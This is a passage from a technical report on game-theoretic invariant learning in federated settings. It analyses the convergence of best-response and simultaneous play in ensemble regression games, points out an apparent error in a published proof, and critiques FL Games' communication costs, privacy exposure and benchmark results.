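The potential also gives the equilibrium ensemble when features are correlated. Fix S and consider how two clients would have to divide it between them to make P as small as possible. On each feature, the client with the larger covariance with the label should take as much weight as the bounds allow. Substituting this division into P leaves, apart from a constant,

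½(R_1(S) + R_2(S)) + Σ_i |ρ_1i − ρ_2i|·|S_i|.

With a shared covariance matrix, the two-client bounded game is pooled training on equal amounts of data plus a penalty on the absolute value of each weight. This is the lasso penalty, which statisticians use because it sets some weights to exactly zero. The penalty on a feature is proportional to how much that feature's covariance with the label differs between the clients. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the rule in Theorem 3. With three clients, the penalty vanishes (provided the ensemble weights stay between −B and B), and the solution uses the median of the three covariances for each feature.

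Convergence does not guarantee a better predictor than pooled training. Let two features have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 at both clients, and let the client optima be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The optima have the same first coefficient and opposite second coefficients, so one would hope for (1, 0). Pooled training on equal amounts of data from each client gives (1, 0), but the game gives (0.5, 0).

With B = 4, the ensemble alternates between (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the first four turns. Then both clients reach their limits on the second feature, and client 1 starts to use the first feature as a substitute, because the two are correlated. Client 2 pushes the first feature's weight the other way for the same reason. That weight swings between 1.5 and 0.5 until client 1 reaches its limit there too. In the formula, the first feature has the same coefficient at both clients, but its covariance with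 the label is 1.5 at client 1 and 0.5 at client 2, so the penalty applies to it.

### General conditions and variational stability

*Self-Triggered Best-Response Dynamics for Continuous Games* (Cortes and Martinez, 2015) shows more generally that best-response dynamics converge to the set of equilibria in a potential game with continuous choices if the utilities are continuous and the potential satisfies a weak form of concavity in each player's choice. The function −P meets this condition.

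An older condition does not require a potential. Let v_k(x) be the gradient of player k's utility with respect to its own choice when everyone's choices are x. The condition, due to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, is that

Σ_k (v_k(x′) − v_k(x))ᵀ(x′_k − x_k) < 0

for any two different combinations x and x′. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and players who continuously adjust their choices along their own gradients reach it from any starting point. The ensemble game never satisfies this. If client 1 adds something to its weights and client 2 subtracts the same thing, the ensemble doesn't change, so neither do the gradients, and the sum is zero.

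Ahuja and colleagues therefore turn to a weaker condition called variational stability, from Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Mirror Descent Learning in Continuous Games*. It compares each combination x only with the equilibria x*:

Σ_k v_k(x)ᵀ(x_k − x*_k) ≤ 0,

with equality only when x is itself an equilibrium. Roughly, the players' gradients taken together point towards the equilibria. There can be more than one equilibrium, which suits a game where only the sum of the weights matters.

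Under this condition, Zhou and colleagues proved that mirror descent converges to the set of equilibria. In mirror descent, every player takes a small step along the gradient of its own utility and then maps the result back into its permitted set. The proof covers the players' actual choices, whereas many earlier proofs covered only their average over time, and it also holds for noisy gradients. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, find that a closely related method gets within ε of a stable equilibrium in an expected number of steps that grows no faster than 1/ε². These results do not cover exact best responses, so even a complete proof of variational stability would not show that the algorithm in Theorem 3 converges.

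The appendix first considers clients with the same covariance matrix. There the sum in the condition equals

Σ_k v_k(x*)ᵀ(x_k − x*_k) − (S − S*)ᵀΣ(S − S*),

up to a constant factor in the gradients. The first part cannot be positive, because x* is an equilibrium and no client can gain by moving away from it. The second part is negative unless the two ensembles are equal. This case is correct, and it agrees with a general result that Mertikopoulos and Zhou give: if a game has a concave potential, its set of equilibria is variationally stable.

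### The error in the appendix

Ahuja and colleagues claim that variational stability also holds for unequal covariances if Σ_2 − Σ_1 is positive semidefinite with a smallest eigenvalue of zero. This condition means that client 2's features vary at least as much as client 1's in every direction, and equally in at least one.

A small example contradicts this. Take two uncorrelated features. The first has the same variance at both clients, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero, and the second has variance 1 at client 1 and 2 at client 2. Let the clients share an optimum, and start from an equilibrium where no weight is at a limit, so that both gradients are zero. On the second feature, lower client 1's weight by 1.5 and raise client 2's by 1. The ensemble weight is now 0.5 too low, and the gradients (leaving out a common factor of 2) are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for client 1 and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for client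 2. The sum is

0.5 × (−1.5) + 1 × 1 = 0.25,

which is positive, although the condition requires it to be zero or less. Client 1's gradient points back towards the equilibrium it left. Client 2's points further away from its old weight, and it is twice as strong.

The mistake is in equation 55 of the appendix. Let a_i and b_i be the two clients' deviations along the eigenvectors of Σ_2 − Σ_1, and let λ_i be the eigenvalues. The proof needs a lower bound on Σ_i λ_i a_i b_i. It replaces every eigenvalue with the smallest one, assuming this cannot raise the sum. That is true when a_i b_i is positive, but not when the clients have moved in opposite directions. In the example, the sum is −1.5, which is below the claimed lower bound of 0.

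The same problem arises for any pair of unequal variances if the clients share an optimum inside the bounds. Mertikopoulos and Zhou describe something similar in a model of firms that sell the same product. If every firm has the same influence on the price, the equilibrium passes a test for stability, but unequal influences can make it fail. When they drew the influences at random, the equilibrium passed in between 65% and 75% of the markets.

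The clients can still converge when the inequality fails. In the example, both gradients push the ensemble weight up towards the optimum, so small steps would reach it. Dividing each client's term by that client's variance also makes the inequality hold for the second feature, giving −0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25. Rosen already allowed different weights for different players. One can choose these weights separately for each feature if the features are uncorrelated, but not in general if they are correlated.

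### A bounded game that cycles

If the features are correlated and the covariances differ, turn-taking with exact best responses can fail outright. This is a new example, with B = 4 and the following optima and covariance matrices:

- Client 1 has the optimum (1, 4) and Σ_1 = [1, −1; −1, 2].
- Client 2 has the optimum (−4, 4) and Σ_2 = [10, 3; 3, 1].

Both matrices are positive definite, and both optima lie within the bounds. Starting from zero, play goes as follows.

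| Turn | Client that moves | Client 1's weights | Client 2's weights | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 4) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 4) | (−4, −3) | (−3, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 4) | (−4, −3) | (−2, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | (2, 4) | (−4, −4) | (−2, 0) |
| 5 | 1 | (1, 4) | (−4, −4) | (−3, 0) |
| 6 | 2 | (1, 4) | (−4, −3) | (−3, 1) |

After turn 6 the weights are the same as after turn 2, so these four turns repeat forever. The game does have an equilibrium, as Debreu's theorem guarantees, but play never reaches it. At that equilibrium, client 1 plays (1.25, 4), client 2 plays (−4, −3.75), and the ensemble is (−2.75, 0.25).

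From turn 2 onwards, client 1's weight on the second feature stays at 4 and client 2's weight on the first stays at −4. Client 1 can still change its weight x on the first feature, and client 2 its weight y on the second. Their best responses, before the limits apply, are x = 5 + y and y = −3x. If x is above its equilibrium value by a small amount d, the next y is 3d below its own equilibrium value, and the next x is then 3d too low. Each round triples the distance from the equilibrium and reverses its direction, until y reaches its lower limit.

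Small gradient steps avoid the cycle in this game, at least if they start near the equilibrium. They spiral in towards it because neither client reacts fully to the other's last move. Raising the bound B would not help, since the same four ensembles still form a cycle for any B above 4.

The cycle also shows that the condition on Σ_2 − Σ_1 does not guarantee that turn-taking converges. Multiplying one client's covariance matrix by a constant, while keeping that client's optimum fixed, does not change its best responses. Multiplying Σ_2 by about 26.96 therefore leaves the cycle unchanged, but makes Σ_2 − Σ_1 positive semidefinite with a smallest eigenvalue of zero, which meets the appendix's condition.

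Turn-taking works well in some other games with unequal covariances, such as the linear version of Colored MNIST in the previous section. Starting from zero with B = 1, each client has one weight at its limit and one still free after a few rounds. Each further round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the product of the two clients' covariances between shape and colour, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so play converges quickly. If two clients had the same covariance matrix and one free weight each, as here, the factor would be the squared correlation between the two features, which is always below 1.

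It is not known which unequal covariances still let best responses converge. The cycling example needs an extreme contrast, with a correlation of −0.71 at one client and 0.95 at the other, and the arguments above do not settle whether milder differences can also cause cycles. This matters in practice because covariances estimated from separate samples are never exactly equal, so the potential function applies to real data only approximately. The covariances also differ between clients in the main experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, where the spurious features are effects of the label and are therefore correlated with the causal features. In the two-feature experiment, the clients' weights on the spurious feature did settle at opposite limits. For the ten-feature experiments, the paper gives the errors after a fixed number of passes through the data, which do not show whether the clients'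 weights had stopped changing.

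## 2022: FL Games puts the game into a federated system

In May 2022 Gupta and colleagues published FL Games, which turns the ensemble game into a federated algorithm. Each client is a player with its own predictor, and the server updates the representation they share. A shorter version, with more baselines and one more dataset, followed in November for a NeurIPS workshop.

The game suits federated learning because each client can compute its next move from its own data alone, and there is no penalty weight to tune. *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy* (Francis, Tenison and Rish, 2021) had already applied IRM to federated clients, but it kept the penalty. In that method, clients turn inputs into feature vectors and exchange intermediate results through a server, which trains a joint model to minimise the average loss plus a penalty on the size of its gradient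 at each client.

Gupta and colleagues object that IRM has no convergence guarantee and cite *Linear Regression Games* to show that the game has one. But that guarantee applies to linear regressions with bounded weights, where players take turns making exact best responses. In FL Games, the clients train neural networks with unbounded weights and move simultaneously, each taking a single gradient step.

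### One round of training

The server initialises the representation Φ and one predictor w_k for each client. After that, even rounds update Φ and odd rounds update the predictors.

In an even round:

1. Each client goes through all its data and adds up the gradient of its own risk with respect to Φ, with the ensemble held fixed.
2. It sends this gradient to the server.
3. The server weights the gradients by the clients' shares of the data, takes one step on Φ, and sends the new Φ to everyone.

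This is FedSGD applied to Φ. In the fixed version, Φ stays the identity and the even rounds do nothing.

In an odd round:

1. Each client takes one gradient step on its own predictor, using a batch of 256 of its own examples, to lower its own risk under the ensemble. It treats the other clients' predictors as constants.
2. It puts the new predictor into a buffer of its recent ones and discards the oldest if the buffer is full. The published plots use buffers of five.
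3. It sends the new predictor out, and every other client updates its copy.

All the clients do this at the same time. The ensemble is then the average of the new predictors.

Client k needs copies of the other clients' networks because its gradient depends on the whole ensemble's predictions on its own examples, and those examples cannot leave the client.

### What the copies cost

In the variable version, each predictor takes 390 features and has two hidden layers of 390 units and two outputs, for a total of 305,762 weights. With ten clients, each client downloads nine such networks per predictor round, which is about 2.8 million numbers, or about 28 million across all ten. With 100 clients, as in the MNIST experiments by McMahan and colleagues, the total would be about 3 billion. Under FedAvg, each client downloads one model regardless of the number of clients, so 100 clients would download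 about 31 million numbers in total for a network of this size.

Linear predictors would avoid the problem, because the server could add up their weights and send every client the sum, from which each client would subtract its own part. The sum of several neural networks is not a network of the same size, so the clients need every individual network.

Gupta and colleagues object to turn-taking because it sends every client's best response to all the others, which they say is infeasible over slow or expensive connections. Their own algorithm still does this. Simultaneous play needs fewer rounds, but once all the clients have moved, each has received as many networks as it would have under turn-taking.

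*Multiplayer Federated Learning* (Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou, 2025) describes a later framework with the same structure and the same communication burden. Each client controls its own part of a joint action and has its own objective, and the server regularly sends all clients' latest choices to every client. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this suits a small number of organisations with reliable connections, and suggest compressing the messages. A group of hospitals would fit that description, but the phones and sensors that Gupta and colleagues mention when they discuss communication overhead would not.

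The buffers need no extra messages because each client has already received the past predictors and can store them. In November, Gupta and colleagues gave a different reason, that a running sum over past predictors is easy to update, but this sum works directly only for linear predictors. With neural networks, a client must either keep five versions of each opponent's network (45 networks if there are ten clients) or store the opponents' outputs on its own data. Those outputs go out of date whenever Φ changes.

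### What the copies reveal

A paragraph on privacy in the November version deals with the outer objective. Minimising the sum of the clients' risks over Φ would normally require pooled data, but FedSGD computes the same gradient without pooling.

Neither version discusses the privacy of the predictors. Under FedAvg, a client sees only the average of everyone's models, but in FL Games each client has to receive the others' predictors one by one. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one, therefore can't protect them. It would work for the gradients of Φ, because the server needs only their weighted sum.

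Each client therefore sees every other client's network before and after a step computed on 256 examples, and also knows the rest of the ensemble. The change in the weights contains information about those examples, and researchers have reconstructed training images from gradients in other federated systems. Gupta and colleagues do not measure how much their predictors reveal, and their algorithm adds no noise to hide it. This could be a serious obstacle for hospitals, since other hospitals receive the predictors, not just a trusted server.

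In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that methods which learn invariant relationships explicitly, from data, representations or distributions, violate the federated principles of privacy and limited communication. Their method learns the relationships implicitly.

### Three changes to the 2020 method

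The first change is that clients move simultaneously instead of taking turns, which keeps the time per cycle from growing in proportion to the number of clients.

The buffers are meant to reduce the oscillations seen in the 2020 runs. In FL Games, a client responds to its opponents' past predictors as well as their current ones, and the average over several past rounds changes more slowly than the latest predictors do. The printed formula adds this average to the current predictors instead of replacing them. Gupta and colleagues want to make the oscillations less frequent so that a good stopping point is easier to find. They do not claim that the buffers make play converge, and they leave a theoretical analysis of the smoothed dynamics to future work.

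The last change is that FL Games updates Φ using the gradient over each client's whole dataset. The 2020 algorithm used one small batch at a time, and the extra rounds made V-IRM slow. Each client now does more computation per message, but the messages to the server stay the same size. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gain to Φ taking large steps towards its global optimum, but a more likely explanation is that the full gradient is less noisy. Although adding up gradients over many batches does give a longer vector, they train Φ with Adam, which largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient.

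As in V-IRM, nothing restricts the search to equilibria, so a more accurate gradient does not by itself favour a representation that drops the spurious feature.

### Accuracy on Colored MNIST

The experiments use the familiar benchmarks, with two training clients of 30,000 images each and a third client for testing. The scores are means over five runs. The last two columns of the table below give accuracy separately for images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour does not, calculated as for the 2020 results.

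| Method | Training | Test | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5 | 12.5 ± 4.3 | 99 | 3 |
| Turn-taking F-IRM | 55.8 | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 54 | 68 |
| Turn-taking V-IRM | 56.4 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 55 | 65 |
| Turn-taking F-IRM, buffers | 62.8 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 62 | 67 |
| Turn-taking V-IRM, buffers and full gradients | 61.0 | 65.8 ± 3.3 | 60 | 66 |
| Simultaneous F-IRM | 58.0 | 67.1 ± 3.0 | 56 | 68 |
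| Simultaneous V-IRM | 52.9 | 68.3 ± 5.2 | 50 | 70 |
| Simultaneous F-IRM, buffers | 61.1 | 67.2 ± 3.0 | 60 | 68 |
| Simultaneous V-IRM, buffers and full gradients | 63.1 | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 63 | 66 |

Every version of the game has far higher test accuracy than FedAvg, but the versions are hard to tell apart from each other. Simultaneous V-IRM has the highest mean, 1.8 points above turn-taking F-IRM, though with five runs the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points.

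Simultaneous V-IRM's ensembles were right on only half of the images where colour agreed with the label, so on average they were using colour backwards. That helps with a test client whose colours are wrong 90% of the time. The split therefore casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' explanation that the method's top score comes from a representation of truly causal features. If colour instead agreed with the label 90% of the time, simultaneous V-IRM would score about 52% and the full parallel method, in the last row, about 63%, although the parallel method's published test score is lower than simultaneous V-IRM's.

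By this measure, the modifications help. The gap between the last two columns shrinks in all four cases where buffers, or buffers and full gradients, are added to an otherwise identical method. The full parallel method has the smallest gap, about 3 points. However, the runs still ended at a threshold on training accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from where they stopped. There is also no run of V-IRM with only one of the two modifications, so it is unclear how much of its improvement comes from the buffers and how much from the full gradients.

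### The other benchmarks

Gupta and colleagues also built Spurious CIFAR10, a harder test made from small colour photographs. The task is to tell vehicles from animals, and the spurious feature is a black patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left or top right corner. The label noise and patch probabilities match the label noise and colour probabilities in Colored MNIST. The November version adds Colored Desprites from the 2020 experiments. Test accuracies for some of the methods were as follows.

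| Method | Colored Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 | Colored Desprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 13.3 ± 2.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 22.6 ± 2.3 |
| Turn-taking F-IRM | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 47.4 ± 4.3 | 52.9 ± 4.4 |
| Simultaneous F-IRM, buffers | 71.4 ± 4.2 | 49.6 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 6.0 |
| Simultaneous V-IRM, buffers and full gradients | 69.4 ± 5.5 | 49.9 ± 5.7 | 68.9 ± 6.5 |

The game works best on Colored Fashion MNIST. The full parallel method reached a training accuracy of 71.9%, a few points below the 75% that shape alone allows, and was almost equally accurate whether or not colour agreed with the label.

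On Spurious CIFAR10, the ensembles seem to have learned nothing useful. With the frogs removed, the dataset has five kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Since a quarter of the labels are flipped, a rule that always answers "animal" is right about 53% of the time. The best accuracy in the May paper was 52.1 ± 1.6%, for simultaneous F-IRM without buffers. The ensembles rely much less on the patch than FedAvg does, but they also hardly recognise the objects.

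Gupta and colleagues base their argument for learning Φ on Colored Desprites, where V-IRM beat F-IRM. Part of that lead comes from again predicting against the colour. The full parallel method, which had a training accuracy of 54.3%, was right on about 51% of images where colour agreed with the label and 71% where it did not. Some of the gain is real, however, because if colour agreed with the label half the time, this method would score about 61% and turn-taking F-IRM about 53%.

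The November version also adds two federated baselines. FedProx penalises a client's model for moving far from the server's, and FedBN keeps some normalisation layers local. On Colored MNIST, FedProx reached a test accuracy of 29.3% and FedBN 47.2%, both with training accuracies above 99%. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, because both features are noisy, so these networks must have memorised their training images. This makes them weak baselines for methods that stop early, and a fairer comparison would have given them a stopping rule too.

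The versions also differ in smaller ways. On Spurious CIFAR10, turn-taking F-IRM drops from 47.36% to 45.36% in the main results, although an appendix table still has the old number, wrongly labelled as a Colored Fashion MNIST result. Simultaneous F-IRM with buffers rises from 49.56% to 54.71%, which makes it the best method on that dataset. Gupta and colleagues do not explain either change. The November version also illustrates one Colored MNIST prediction with LIME, a tool that marks the parts of an image that influenced a model. According to the text, FedAvg used only the background, while FL Games used the digit's strokes and some background. However, the text and the caption assign the pictures to different methods.

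### Oscillations and "rounds to equilibrium"

The clearest effect of the buffers is to make the oscillations less frequent. On Colored MNIST, the accuracy of turn-taking F-IRM oscillates at every step without buffers. With buffers of five past predictors, it oscillates only about every 50 rounds, and about every 40 on the other datasets. This leaves much more time to pick a stopping point, but the final predictor still depends on where in the oscillation training stops.

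Gupta and colleagues also count the communication rounds that each method needs to reach equilibrium. The November version gives these means:

| Method | Colored Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 | Colored Desprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking F-IRM | 158.0 | 339.5 | 367.9 |
| Turn-taking F-IRM, buffers | 113.2 | 304.0 | 257.0 |
| Simultaneous F-IRM | 134.2 | 237.4 | 233.1 |
| Simultaneous F-IRM, buffers | 58.4 | 217.6 | 210.4 |
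| Turn-taking V-IRM | 454.8 | 557.6 | 628.6 |
| Turn-taking V-IRM, buffers and full gradients | 189.0 | 363.3 | 455.5 |
| Simultaneous V-IRM | 367.3 | 498.7 | 520.9 |
| Simultaneous V-IRM, buffers and full gradients | 127.8 | 102.4 | 203.0 |

FL Games keeps the 2020 stopping rule, so these numbers measure the time until training accuracy first falls below the chosen threshold after the warm-up. "Equilibrium" is the wrong word for that point, because the clients would have kept changing their predictors if training had continued. A method whose accuracy falls earlier or further gets a lower count, whether or not it is closer to an equilibrium.

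The warm-up may account for many of the rounds in the fastest results. For V-IRM, it lasts one pass through the data. If that means each client's own data in batches of 256, the warm-up takes about 117 steps on Colored Fashion MNIST and 88 on Spurious CIFAR10. The full parallel method stopped after 128 and 102 rounds, respectively. If a round counts as a step, it stopped almost as soon as the stopping rule allowed.

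The counts also show that simultaneous play reduces waiting time but not the amount of data clients send. With two clients, each client updates twice as often as under turn-taking. If a method needed a fixed number of updates, the number of rounds would halve, but for F-IRM on Colored Fashion MNIST it fell only from 158 to 134. Each client therefore made and sent about 1.7 times as many updates.

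### From two clients to ten

The saving in time should grow with the number of clients. To test this, Gupta and colleagues divided the data among 2, 3, 5 or 10 training clients. Colour agreed with the label at rates spaced evenly across the clients, from 70% to 90%. Under turn-taking F-IRM, the number of rounds rose sharply with the number of clients. Simultaneous play avoided that rise and had similar or better test accuracy.

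On Colored Desprites, test accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% under turn-taking for every number of clients, and between 56% and 59% under simultaneous play. Adding clients did not reduce accuracy, but it was low to begin with. The setting is also a little easier than the standard two-client benchmark, in which neither client does better by following shape when shape and colour conflict. Here at least one does, because one client has data where colour is right 70% of the time and shape is the better guide.

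Gupta and colleagues also tried more classes, giving each class its own colour in training. With ten classes, simultaneous F-IRM reached 69.3% test accuracy on Colored MNIST. Its training accuracy was 82.2%. If the label noise is the same, shape alone allows at most 75%, so the ensemble must still have been relying partly on colour.

### Closer to best responses

Gupta and colleagues also let clients take more steps between messages, as FedAvg does. With F-IRM, they raised the number of steps from one to about 117, which is a full pass through the client's data. A full pass brings clients closer to the best response that the theory assumes, but can still fall short of it. It also moves them much further than one full-gradient step would. Gupta and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe it as an exact best response and as equivalent to gradient descent on the whole dataset.

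With more local steps, training accuracy on Colored MNIST stabilized, but test accuracy fell. Gupta and colleagues call the convergence reassuring and accept the lower test accuracy as a trade-off for using the method in practice.

The clients' optima suggest that the accuracy curve could look flat even if the game had not converged. If best responses were nearly exact, the ensemble would alternate between the two optima. Both follow colour when it conflicts with shape, so the predicted labels would never change. Test accuracy would meanwhile drop towards 10%. The published test accuracies fell only part of the way, so the clients were presumably still some distance from exact best responses. On the other benchmarks, the November version reports higher training accuracy with more local steps, as expected if the ensemble was returning to the spurious feature. However, it also describes the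 test accuracies there as high.

Local steps can provably save communication in some games. Yoon and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which each client takes several gradient steps on its own choice, with the others' choices fixed at their last known values, before the next exchange. With exact gradients and small enough steps, it converges to an equilibrium. With noisy gradients it reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, or the equilibrium itself if the steps shrink over time. One of their conditions is that some equilibrium x* and some μ > 0 satisfy

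F(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² for every x,

where F(x) collects each player's gradient of its own loss and F(x*) = 0. The ensemble game can't meet this condition, even with linear predictors, for the same reason that it fails Rosen's. If two clients make opposite changes at an equilibrium, the gradients stay at zero, so the left side is zero and the right side is positive.

### An application to radio networks

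Bou Chaaya, Samarakoon and Bennis (2023), in *Federated Learning Games for Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces via Causal Representations*, applied FL Games to configuring a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small elements that reflect radio signals with adjustable delays and can steer a signal around an obstacle. In their simulations, a network chooses between two settings of the panel using measurements of the radio channel. They train it on data from two environments that differ in the spacing of the elements and the typical position of the receiver, and test it on a third.

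In the training environments, FedAvg and variable FL Games were both about 90% accurate. In the test environment, FedAvg fell to 68% and variable FL Games to 80%. A version of FL Games with a fixed Φ reached 85%, but its Φ was not the identity. Bou Chaaya and colleagues gave it the angles and distances that determine the channel, while FedAvg used the raw measurements. Buffers were unnecessary because the predictors hardly oscillated on this data.

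The paper did find the same effect of local computation. Variable FL Games lost about 8% of its accuracy with 15 local updates, and the fixed version lost 2% with seven, while FedAvg improved slightly. The paper attributes the loss to clients overfitting to their own data without accounting for their opponents' moves.

The 12-point lead over FedAvg is weak evidence that the game itself helps. The variable version had a network for Φ that FedAvg lacked. The test environment's element spacing of 0.4 wavelengths was also between the training values of 0.25 and 0.5, although the receiver's position had a new distribution. Most importantly, the printed algorithm averages the networks' weights instead of their outputs. If clients have equal amounts of data and each takes one plain gradient step, the averaged network gets the same update as under FedSGD with half the learning rate. If the simulations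 followed the printed algorithm, they compared two forms of pooled training.

No one appears to have published a replication of the original FL Games experiments. IBM's *Out-of-Distribution generalization (OoD)* repository, archived in July 2024, contains the code for the 2020 game and for *Linear Regression Games*. There seems to be no public code for the federated version, so the thresholds used to stop its runs are unknown.

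## From 2022: what happens when all clients move at once

Gupta and colleagues replaced turn-taking with simultaneous play to save time, but they did not prove that it converges. With linear predictors, clients overshoot if they all give exact best responses at once, but if they take small gradient steps, the ensemble follows the same path as pooled training. The hand calculations below for the ensemble game are new to this report.

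### Everyone corrects the same error

Take m clients with linear predictors and no bounds, and let the ensemble be the sum S = w_1 + … + w_m. An exact best response by client k would take the ensemble all the way to its own optimum if nobody else moved, so the client adds w*_k − S to its weights. If all the clients do this in the same round, the new ensemble is

S′ = S + Σ_k (w*_k − S).

When the clients share an optimum w*, this becomes

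S′ − w* = −(m − 1)(S − w*).

When m clients move at once, each corrects the whole error, so together they correct it m times over. The error changes sign every round. Its size stays the same with two clients, doubles with three and grows ninefold with ten. If the optimum is 1 and play starts from zero, two clients produce ensembles that alternate between 2 and 0, while three produce 3, −3, 9 and −15. If the clients took turns, the first to move would take the ensemble to 1, and nobody would move again. The feature covariances make no difference here, because an exact best response does not depend on them.

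Clients can avoid overshooting by moving only part of the way. If each one moves a fraction α of the distance to its best response, the error is multiplied by 1 − αm each round, so it shrinks if and only if 0 < α < 2/m. With ten clients, each would have to move less than a fifth of the way. Setting α = 1/m removes the error in one round.

The same formula covers rounds in which only p clients take part, with p replacing m in the factor. A server that picks two clients per round therefore gets the two-client cycle if they respond exactly, however many others sit out. Picking one client per round is the same as having clients take turns in random order.

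If the clients' optima differ, the factor is the same, but the error is the distance from the unweighted mean of the optima. With partial responses the ensemble settles at that mean, which is a compromise and not an invariant predictor. The individual weights don't settle, because in every round client k still adds α times the difference between its own optimum and the mean. These additions cancel in the sum, so the ensemble converges even though this game has no equilibrium.

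### With bounds, agreement is the problem

In the bounded game, two clients whose disagreements concern uncorrelated features reached the equilibrium by taking turns. The example below shows what happens on a single feature with B = 4 when the clients instead start from zero and give exact best responses simultaneously.

| Round | Weights (optima 1 and 3) | Ensemble | Weights (optima 1 and 1) | Ensemble |
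|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 4 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 4) | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 4 | (−3, 4) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | (−3, 4) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The clients that disagree reach (−3, 4), the same equilibrium as when they take turns. The clients that agree cycle forever, and a larger B would not stop the cycling because their weights never come near the limits.

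When two clients move at once, they are playing two separate turn-taking games. Client 1's weight in round 5 depends only on client 2's weight in round 4, which depends only on client 1's weight in round 3, and so on. The remaining weights form a second chain. Each chain reaches an equilibrium. If the clients' optima differ, there is only one equilibrium, so both chains end at the same pair of weights. If the optima are equal, every pair of weights that adds up to the optimum is an equilibrium, and the chains settle on different pairs. One chain has client 1 playing 1 and client 2 playing 0, and the other has the reverse. Each round combines one client's weight from the first chain with the other client's weight from the second.

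This is a problem in the confounder model that motivated the bounded game, where the causal features are the ones the clients agree on. Starting from zero, the ensemble's causal coefficients would alternate between twice their correct value and zero, while the spurious coefficients would settle at their cautious equilibrium values. The ensemble would therefore predict from the spurious features alone in every second round.

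Clients that nearly agree do almost as badly. With optima of 1 and 1.01, the ensemble stayed close to 1 throughout 400 rounds of turn-taking. Under simultaneous play, it alternates between 0 and about 2 for 600 rounds, and the swings take another 200 rounds to die out. Three clients with a shared optimum of 1 do even worse, because their errors double until all of them hit the limits. The ensemble then jumps between −12 and 12.

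Partial responses solve this problem too, at least if the clients have the same covariance matrix. The potential function P from the analysis of turn-taking falls whenever one client moves to its best response. If all m clients move 1/m of the way, their combined weights end up at the average of the m points they would have reached by moving alone. Since P is convex, its value at this average is no higher than its average value at those points, so P falls in every round until every client is at its best response. The same argument works for any smaller fraction. The ensemble therefore converges to the same point as under turn-taking. If the optima are 1 and 3 and the clients take half-steps, the ensemble stays at 2 for the first five rounds, then falls towards 1 as client 2 approaches its limit.

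### Gradient steps retrace pooled training

The clients in FL Games take gradient steps instead of exact best responses. Suppose that the predictors are linear and unbounded, the representation is fixed, and each client takes one plain gradient step with learning rate η. Adding something to w_k adds the same thing to the ensemble, so the gradient of client k's risk with respect to its own weights is ∇R_k(S). Adding up all the steps gives

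S′ = S − η Σ_k ∇R_k(S).

If the clients have equal amounts of data, this is a FedSGD update on the pooled risk with learning rate mη, or η/m if the ensemble is an average instead of a sum. The ensemble therefore passes through the same predictors as FedSGD if both start from the same point. This holds for any differentiable loss, and for small batches if both methods use the same ones. With unequal amounts of data, each client's learning rate would have to be proportional to its share of the data for the two methods to match.

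Learning the representation makes no difference as long as the predictors on top of it are linear. The server's updates of Φ in FL Games are already FedSGD updates, and they depend on the clients' predictors only through the ensemble. The procedure then trains one network on the pooled risk, alternating between updating its last layer and updating the rest.

A similar result holds when clients take several local steps between messages. Client k treats the other predictors as constants, so its steps take the ensemble along the same path as a FedAvg client that starts from S and trains on its own data. Call the resulting change Δ_k. FedAvg moves the shared model by the average of these changes, whereas in the game the ensemble moves by their sum:

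FedAvg: θ′ = θ + (1/m) Σ_k Δ_k
Game: S′ = S + Σ_k Δ_k

This explains why more local computation is risky in the game. Suppose ten clients have one feature and a shared optimum, and each local step covers 1% of the remaining distance. If clients take 22 local steps per round, each moves 19.8% of the way, and the error shrinks very slowly from round to round. With 23 steps, each moves 20.6% of the way, and the error grows. Scaling every client's move down by a factor of m would fix this, but it would turn the game into FedAvg.

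In the linear case, then, simultaneous gradient play cannot produce a more invariant predictor than FedSGD. If FL Games does so, the gain must come from bounds on the weights, non-linear predictors, the optimiser or the stopping point, all of which this case leaves out.

FL Games doesn't use bounds, so bounds can't explain its results, but non-linear predictors might. For a small step, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to its weights. If all the clients' networks had the same derivatives, a small step would still change the ensemble as pooled training does. This equivalence with pooled training breaks down as the networks develop different internal features, but this argument gives no reason to think the difference favours invariance.

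The optimiser is a more interesting candidate. Gupta and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step using an estimate of gradient size. In the extreme case, every step has the same length and the gradient determines only its direction. Suppose two clients have optima of 1 and 3, equal variances and no bounds on their weights. Starting from zero, both raise their weights until the ensemble reaches 1. Client 1 then steps down by as much as client 2 steps up, so the ensemble stays near 1. The bounded game would also have ended there, whereas pooled training would have gone on to 2. In practice, Adam's estimate of gradient size changes slowly, so client 1 would take shorter steps near its own optimum and the ensemble would probably stop somewhere between 1 and 2.

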